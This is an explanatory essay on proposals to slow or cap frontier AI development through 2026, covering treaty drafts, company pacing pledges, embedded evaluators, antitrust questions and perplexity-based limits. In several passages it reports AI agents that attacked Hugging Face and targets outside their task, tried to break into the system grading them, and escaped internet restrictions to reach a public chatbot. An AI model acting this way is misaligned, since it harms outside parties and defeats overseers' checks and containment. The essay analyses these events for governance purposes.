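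The draft treaty's main response to these gains is to restrict the research that produces them. The restrictions cover research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work, though researchers could still build specialised AI to find drugs or diagnose disease. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, so a new method in such a run would be a sign that someone had broken the research ban.

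The draft also lets the technical body test new models that its members trained legally. If a model proved unexpectedly capable, the body's director could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days. The old limits would then return unless both the United States and China agreed to keep the tighter ones. Either country could therefore keep a loose limit that benefited it by refusing to agree. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that any such threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. The draft's mechanism can fail when the two governments disagree about the danger.

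The estimates of threefold and sixfold gains come from years when companies paid thousands of people to look for better methods. An effective ban on such research would slow progress considerably, but it would be the hardest part of the agreement to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they worked and put auditors inside high-risk organisations. Governments could also pay them to work on something else, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

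Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to develop an entirely different approach to AI. Even within the current approach, they cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2. At their rate of threefold a year, a similar advance would use up nearly two years of the safety margin. The computing limit therefore depends on the research ban, but inspectors could be much less sure that nobody in a country had found a better algorithm than that the country had declared its chips.

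Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer. The draft limits training much more tightly than the use of existing models, because Scher and colleagues doubted in August 2025 that those models could do much to help create superintelligence. They warned that delay would make the agreement harder to enforce, since governments would need far more intrusive controls once dangerous models existed. Training limits in an agreement signed now would not remove models that already exist, including those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

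Specialists who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally wanted several kinds of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training computation should play.

### Who could lift the ban?

A month before MIRI published its draft, the Future of Life Institute issued the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement aims to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, an aim close to von Wendt's plan.

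Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. More than 71,000 people have signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. A later version of MIRI's paper presents the draft agreement as an example of how such a ban could work.

The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree. A survey could be used, but the result would depend on the question and the majority required. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of the others presumably put the chance below 10%. The condition would therefore already have been met when the Future of Life Institute wrote it if "consensus" meant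 that a simple majority put the risk under 10%, but the ban might last for generations if it meant that nine in ten researchers put the risk under 1%.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed another method in a debate on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He would regulate AI like medicine, where a company has to show independent experts with no money at stake that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. An AI company would have to persuade such experts that it could keep its system under control. He thinks the law would then not need to define superintelligence.

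A panel can approve a system that most scientists still distrust, so its decision would not amount to a consensus. Someone would also have to choose the experts, and many of the people who know most about leading models work for the companies that build them. The United States and China might each prefer a different panel.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected in the same debate that scientists can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. He argued that a ban would leave that work to one officially approved group, which could become a dangerous monopoly. In Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball added that he would have said nothing about a call never to build it, because his concern was the condition "until proven safe". Zvi, who signed the statement, accepts that nobody could prove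 a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

The second condition is no clearer. The statement doesn't specify a referendum or a poll, or whether "the public" means the people of one country or of the whole world. According to Zvi, the Future of Life Institute's own polling found 64% agreement with its position.

MIRI's draft specifies who can lift the ban but gives less detail about the grounds for doing so. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders wait for several things, including years of success in solving alignment problems, general agreement that the methods work and strong protection against misuse. They would also want a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the AI. None of these conditions is binding. The United States and China could together lift the ban over most scientists' objections. Because each has a veto, either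 could also keep the ban in place after scientists were satisfied, or demand concessions on trade or Taiwan in return for agreeing to lift it.

### Four objections

Halting progress would mean giving up useful AI. In the debate with Tegmark, Ball imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and outperformed people at law and programming without threatening anyone. He fears that most legal definitions of superintelligence would ban it too. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice benefits, but people could keep today's models and go on developing specialised ones. Inspectors might struggle to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work, a challenge mentioned in a summary of Scher's 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

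Some of the forgone benefits might be to safety, because more capable AI could help with alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI too weak to be dangerous may be unable to solve the hardest problems, and one strong enough to solve them may already be uncontrollable. They think automating alignment research might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

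The agreement would also give governments new powers to inspect private data centres, question researchers and monitor where some of them worked. Narayanan's warning that defences against superintelligence can concentrate power applies here. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present race is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in charge of an obedient superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research, and suggest keeping the new powers narrow, transparent and under the control of several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time to prevent a danger they might have dealt with in other ways.

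Secret projects are a third worry, because a country that stopped honestly could fall behind one that cheated. Scher and colleagues reply that a serious project needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and many people, any of whom might report it, but they do not promise that inspectors would find every project. If leaders suspected one, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. In the worked game with a 20% risk of disaster, holding back made sense only if each side was at least 44% sure that the other would hold back too. Inspections could raise that confidence a lot without ruling out cheating.

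Many people will object most strongly to the use of force. Scher and colleagues reply that countries already attack projects they consider mortal threats, and that clear rules would make such attacks rarer and more limited. Force would be a last resort, except in emergencies. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat had gone. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the coalition to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

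The Executive Council would review each attack, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Members would also be asked not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a nuclear power might do so anyway if its own data centres were bombed. The draft cites the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as one precedent. Inspectors have been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium since then, and a surviving copy of a model's weights would be far easier to hide.

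### How governments and companies have responded

No government had adopted the draft by December 2026, and the leading AI companies oppose a halt. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, mentions that members of both houses of Congress had asked for concrete proposals. Congress has not passed a ban, and the three frontier AI bills now before it would let a regulator block dangerous models while other development continued.

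Officials and companies have said more about the Future of Life Institute's statement. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball's criticisms and called it a "Stop AI" letter, according to Zvi. Zvi replied that opposing superintelligence is different from opposing all AI, and that people can say they don't want something before they know how to prevent it. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed the statement. That signature doesn't commit Zhipu or China to a computing limit.

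Scher and colleagues acknowledged from the start that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to the treaty. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. In the worked game, building alone stopped being worthwhile at exactly 10% risk. A leader who considered extinction worse than the disaster in that game would stop at a lower risk. But a leader who put the risk at 0.01%, as Ball did when pressed in the debate, could reasonably keep building.

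MIRI has become more willing to describe a gradual route. Its earlier draft advised against smaller steps that would let AI research continue, because MIRI considered the situation already out of control. In the 2026 summary, the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then track their chips, warn each other about large training runs and test inspection methods before accepting any limits. MIRI thinks a crisis or near miss could quickly make such steps politically possible. The July attack on Hugging Face alarmed officials in Washington, but neither the United States nor China has since adopted a limit on training.

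## AI companies' calls for a slower pace, 2023 to 2026

Without a government limit on training, AI companies would have to slow down voluntarily. The first prominent request for a slowdown came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

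No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Even a willing company would have struggled to apply the letter's test, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training computation, and the letter gave no method for comparing models' power.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models about how AI goes wrong, so he now thinks a delay is worth having. He may be right about laboratory research, but governments and companies could also have spent the years since 2023 working out how to check on one another. In July 2026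 Amodei signed a statement complaining that the tools for this did not exist.

### A brake for later

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, and by more after its release. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

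This modest request won broad support. Besides Amodei, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count that found 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. It also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Dean Ball, who had argued against a ban on superintelligence and has since joined OpenAI, signed too. He doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

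Some signatories had serious doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google expected that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and perhaps do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

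Schulman's reason is similar to von Wendt's. A public list of names works like the loudspeaker in the bakers' experiment, but this list didn't show what any company would do with a brake, or when. Sawyer and Amodei signed the same sentence, though Sawyer doubted that pacing would help and Amodei called for it less than two months later.

### Evidence that rivals accepted

Also in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack is one of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind.

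Evidence from outside OpenAI made it harder for competitors to dismiss the attack as the company's carelessness, or its alarm as advertising. The attack had an outside victim, which had detected it for itself. Two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, then published a postmortem, as Martin notes, so nobody had to take OpenAI's word for what happened. Rivals had also seen similar behaviour in their own models. Amodei acknowledges less severe incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere, and thinks every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

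The agents did little economic damage, but they worried Amodei because they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He reasons that a more skilled swarm with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

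Someone could accept the evidence without accepting this forecast. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions that the year's AI hacks could be read as the behaviour of an uncontrollable technology or as ordinary negligence across the industry. If negligence explains them, better security might be enough, and companies could keep their current pace.

Amodei's other reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its own AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% over the five months ending in August, according to a University of Cambridge paper cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The paper is by 22 experts, including senior scientists at Anthropic,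 OpenAI and Microsoft.

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. One of his posts drew more than 172 million views, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%.

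As long as executives voiced such fears only in private, no company could count on its rivals sharing them. Coxon was hopeful about coordination and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He described Anthropic's staff as well aware of the danger but locked into a race because they believed someone less careful would otherwise get there first, a belief von Wendt calls a fallacy.

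### Three steps and the replies

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at an OpenAI staff meeting. Amodei published his essay the next day. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI's capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training.

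He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside safety assessors, called embedded evaluators, the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

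Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. That weekend he said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public share sale, which made his support more costly than a social media post. Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

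The executives had not all agreed to the same thing. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that withholds its best model from the public can still use it to build the next one, so recursive self-improvement, Amodei's first concern, could continue without slowing.

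Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, as it did at Hugging Face.

### Seeing inside a rival's company

A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down too, and embedded evaluators could tell it. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

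By mid-October 2026, six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly criticise these without revealing the redacted material.

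Suppose Anthropic promises not to use a new model for research on its successor for two weeks. Outsiders can't see whether it keeps the promise, but an evaluator could check and publish the answer. OpenAI would then learn whether Anthropic had kept its word without learning how good the new model was. Keeping the model's abilities private matters because, in the model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing who is ahead can make the race more dangerous.

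Even a mediocre evaluator could help. In the worked game, two developers that put the risk of disaster at 20% both built, because each saw only a 40% chance that the other would hold back and needed a 44% chance to hold back itself. If an evaluator caught 30% of broken promises and never raised a false alarm, a clean report would raise each developer's confidence in the other to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), or 49%, enough for both to hold back. If the developers put the risk at 15%, they would need 63% confidence, and the evaluator would have to catch about 61% of broken promises.

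Those figures depend on rivals trusting the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR, and some need its approval to publish. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds model designs partly because evaluators may also work for competitors. METR also keeps this team's work from its colleagues on other Anthropic projects. These barriers protect secrets but would make it harder for one evaluator to compare two companies. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that the companies are doing something useful but have not delivered the full access they promised.

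Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and that the company had objected to how it was done. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports both accounts.

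Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. Whatever OpenAI's motive, an employee there might now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward. Five days after the announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

### What competition law allows

Each company can admit evaluators or slow down on its own, but rivals that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or simply restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

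*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a plain restriction on output, in which case a safety argument would probably not save it. Companies take a greater legal risk by promising to slow down together than by investing jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and that the law protects them.

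Antitrust officials have mostly opposed a special exemption for AI. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said combining one with regulation sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, invited worried companies to see him. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety cooperation with sharing cybersecurity information, which officials approved in a 2014 policy statement. On that model, companies could tell each other about vulnerabilities, accidents and defences, but the statement does not settle whether they may agree on release dates or the pace of development.

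Within a week of Amodei's essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company (now SpaceXAI), according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which made the plaintiffs' AI subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs said they did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

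Companies can therefore publish evidence of danger, slow down alone and lobby for a law, but exchanging promises is risky, even though each side in an assurance game needs such promises from the other. A government speed limit would avoid this problem because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

### What the companies have done

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply, according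 to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their own work anyway.

| When | What the company did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
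| August 2026 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An agent had reached a public chatbot through a gap in internet restrictions |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests |
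| November 2026 | Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January | To strengthen security and alignment; no incident |
| November 2026 | Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research on the next | To keep automated research from speeding up unsupervised |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation that testing more capable models internally had become riskier. OpenAI's September pause in training was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Both pauses followed failures that OpenAI had to fix, so they are weak evidence of whether it would slow down to let safety research catch up. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because the company says no incident prompted it. But Anthropic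 describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and either company can resume whenever it likes.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law based on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they started to train it or use it internally, as well as at release.
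- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block dangerous ones, including during training.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

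The waiting period between models is the most concrete attempt yet to slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each model halves the time needed for the one after. Ten generations would take about 240 days, with the last few arriving within hours or days of each other. If the company had to wait 60 days after each model before starting the next, they would take about 780 days. With a 14-day wait, which Anthropic now uses, they would take only 366. In practice the delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

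Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. A company that fears falling behind its rivals would accept a shorter wait alone than if they had to wait too. Amodei also left the values of the capability thresholds to a qualified agency, so the companies have yet to agree on the hardest part, what those values should be.

### Is it really so hard, and is it sincere?

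Five months before Amodei's first essay, Katja Grace, who researches AI's likely impact, asked why coordinating a slowdown should be difficult. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and that they are among the most powerful and capable people in the world. She thought that if the four wanted a mutual pause, they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police it. She also suggested that at least one of them could probably contact China's leader directly.

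The arithmetic supports Grace, because if each rival is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 43% with eight rivals and 73% with three. What happened in September also partly supports her, since the four endorsed the same essay in less than a weekend. They then had to deal with competition law, a sceptical president and a rival at Meta who had not joined them. Grace's question is still embarrassing for them, because the law did not stop them from defining what they would slow down or from saying publicly how long each would wait.

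David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to shut out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits but makers of small custom models can't. He also called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which answers much of the complaint about costs. Where regulators drew the boundary would still matter, because a start-up that caught up with the leaders would have to meet the same requirements.

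Other critics think the companies mainly want to protect their position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the September essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Alberto notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else at the time, so slowing down was less of a sacrifice for them than for a company trying to catch up. But a company's motives don't determine whether the rule it proposes would work. Outsiders can judge the proposals better by what the companies stand to lose from them. Anthropic loses something from a six-week delay, but it might make money from a licence requirement that kept out new rivals.

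Some people think pacing is too weak. Coxon thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on any improvement to models. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training more powerful models, and that many think the strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's main stated objection, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, would not apply to such a pause.

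### Slower and never

Companies can agree to go slower without agreeing on what nobody should build. Suppose AI would become uncontrollable after its abilities had doubled four more times. If they doubled every six months, companies would build an uncontrollable system in two years. At half that pace, they would build it in four. The extra two years would help only if researchers found a way to control the system in that time, or if people decided not to build it.

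Amodei is relying on the research to reduce the risk, and thinks an extra year or two could reduce it greatly. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and he gives no test for it. Even his fifth principle would let a company pass any capability threshold once its safeguards had improved enough. He comes closest to a prohibition when he writes that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

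A slower pace is easier to agree on because people can support it for different reasons. Someone who thinks superintelligence will always be too dangerous can favour a delay, as can someone who expects to build it safely in 2030. But they will disagree again when the delay ends, and until then they need a way to measure progress. A company could release fewer models while its internal research sped up, or use less computation while better algorithms made up the difference. A ban on a particular kind of system would require a definition of that system, and the executives who endorsed pacing in September did not offer one. On the day Amodei published his five principles, OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a fixed line, with shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's.

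## OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by measured capability

On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published his five principles, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, sets out two principles. First, superintelligence should stay within a limit set relative to human ability, and that limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Second, developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

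OpenAI adds that it would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant people lost control of their future, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. This is close to what von Wendt hoped developers would say. But a rival has little reason to rely on such a promise unless both mean the same thing by losing control, so Altman and Brockman also suggest something to measure.

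### Could a perfectly aligned AI be out of control?

Altman and Brockman warn that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They don't explain how, but an example shows what they might mean. Suppose a government asks a perfectly aligned AI to redesign its tax system and gets ten thousand pages that no economist can follow. Ministers can reject the plan, and the AI would accept their decision, but they can't judge whether they should. If its earlier plans worked, they will probably approve this one too. After a few years, the AI is running the economy with their permission, and they can no longer tell when to withdraw that permission.

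The off-switch game gives another reason to measure AI against people. The robot in that game defers to a person only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. So people could keep control by limiting the robot or by getting better at judging its proposals. This fits OpenAI's idea that the limit could rise as human abilities grow.

A sceptic could reply that people want to stay in charge, so an AI that took charge would not be perfectly aligned. This is partly a dispute about what "aligned" means. But nobody could confirm that an AI was perfectly aligned without understanding what it was doing, and a limit would also protect people who had wrongly judged that it was.

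Zvi praises the post in *AI #197* and also opposes handing the future over to AI. But he expects strong pressure for a handover once superintelligence exists, and thinks every known alternative looks even worse in some way. He argues that if nobody has a good plan for living with an aligned superintelligence, it makes no sense to keep trying to build one. OpenAI's proposal postpones this problem, since a limit that can rise may eventually permit the system it was meant to prevent. In a message quoted by NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, and that "the details will matter a lot".

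### Perplexity

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on each token in the text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the token a 50% chance, and 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance.

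Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the average loss over a long text. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.7. A model with a perplexity of 6.7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens.

Developers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Most then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well, to turn it into an assistant that can write code or work through a problem.

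Companies usually keep their pretraining results secret. But in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the average loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training.

| Model | Average loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
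| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, but he doesn't know which |

Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from better prediction, even though nobody can foresee which ability will appear at which loss. Ordinary tests become less informative as models master them, while loss has stayed informative since GPT-2. He also thinks AI could conceivably make a great many discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring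 AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date.

### How fast the loss is falling

Two days later METR published its own analysis of OpenAI's figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

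Progress of this kind normally slows down. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls along a power law as developers use bigger models, more data and more computation. For example, if each tenfold increase in computation cut loss by 10%, the first would lower it by 0.10, from 1.00 to 0.90, and the second by 0.09, to 0.81. Steady growth in computation would therefore bring smaller and smaller gains, so something else must explain the bend.

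Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and in smaller part to the automation of AI research, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and computing power at once. If so, part of the fall is catching up and won't continue.

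The explanation matters for anyone planning a limit because it affects the estimate of how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76 to 0.69. That would take a little over five months at the recent rate and about three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right, the average since 2022, roughly 0.06 a year, may be a better guide, and at that rate the fall would take a little over a year.

The data are also limited. METR had 13 models from one company, and only a few came after the bend. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

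Anthropic has since published its own curve, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model had a much lower loss and scored well above the company's best released model on an index of general ability. That makes it less likely that rapid recent progress is only a quirk of OpenAI's test.

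### What a shared limit would need

Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's figures which company is ahead. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A Chinese inspector and an American company would have to agree on what the number meant before they could use a limit of 0.70.

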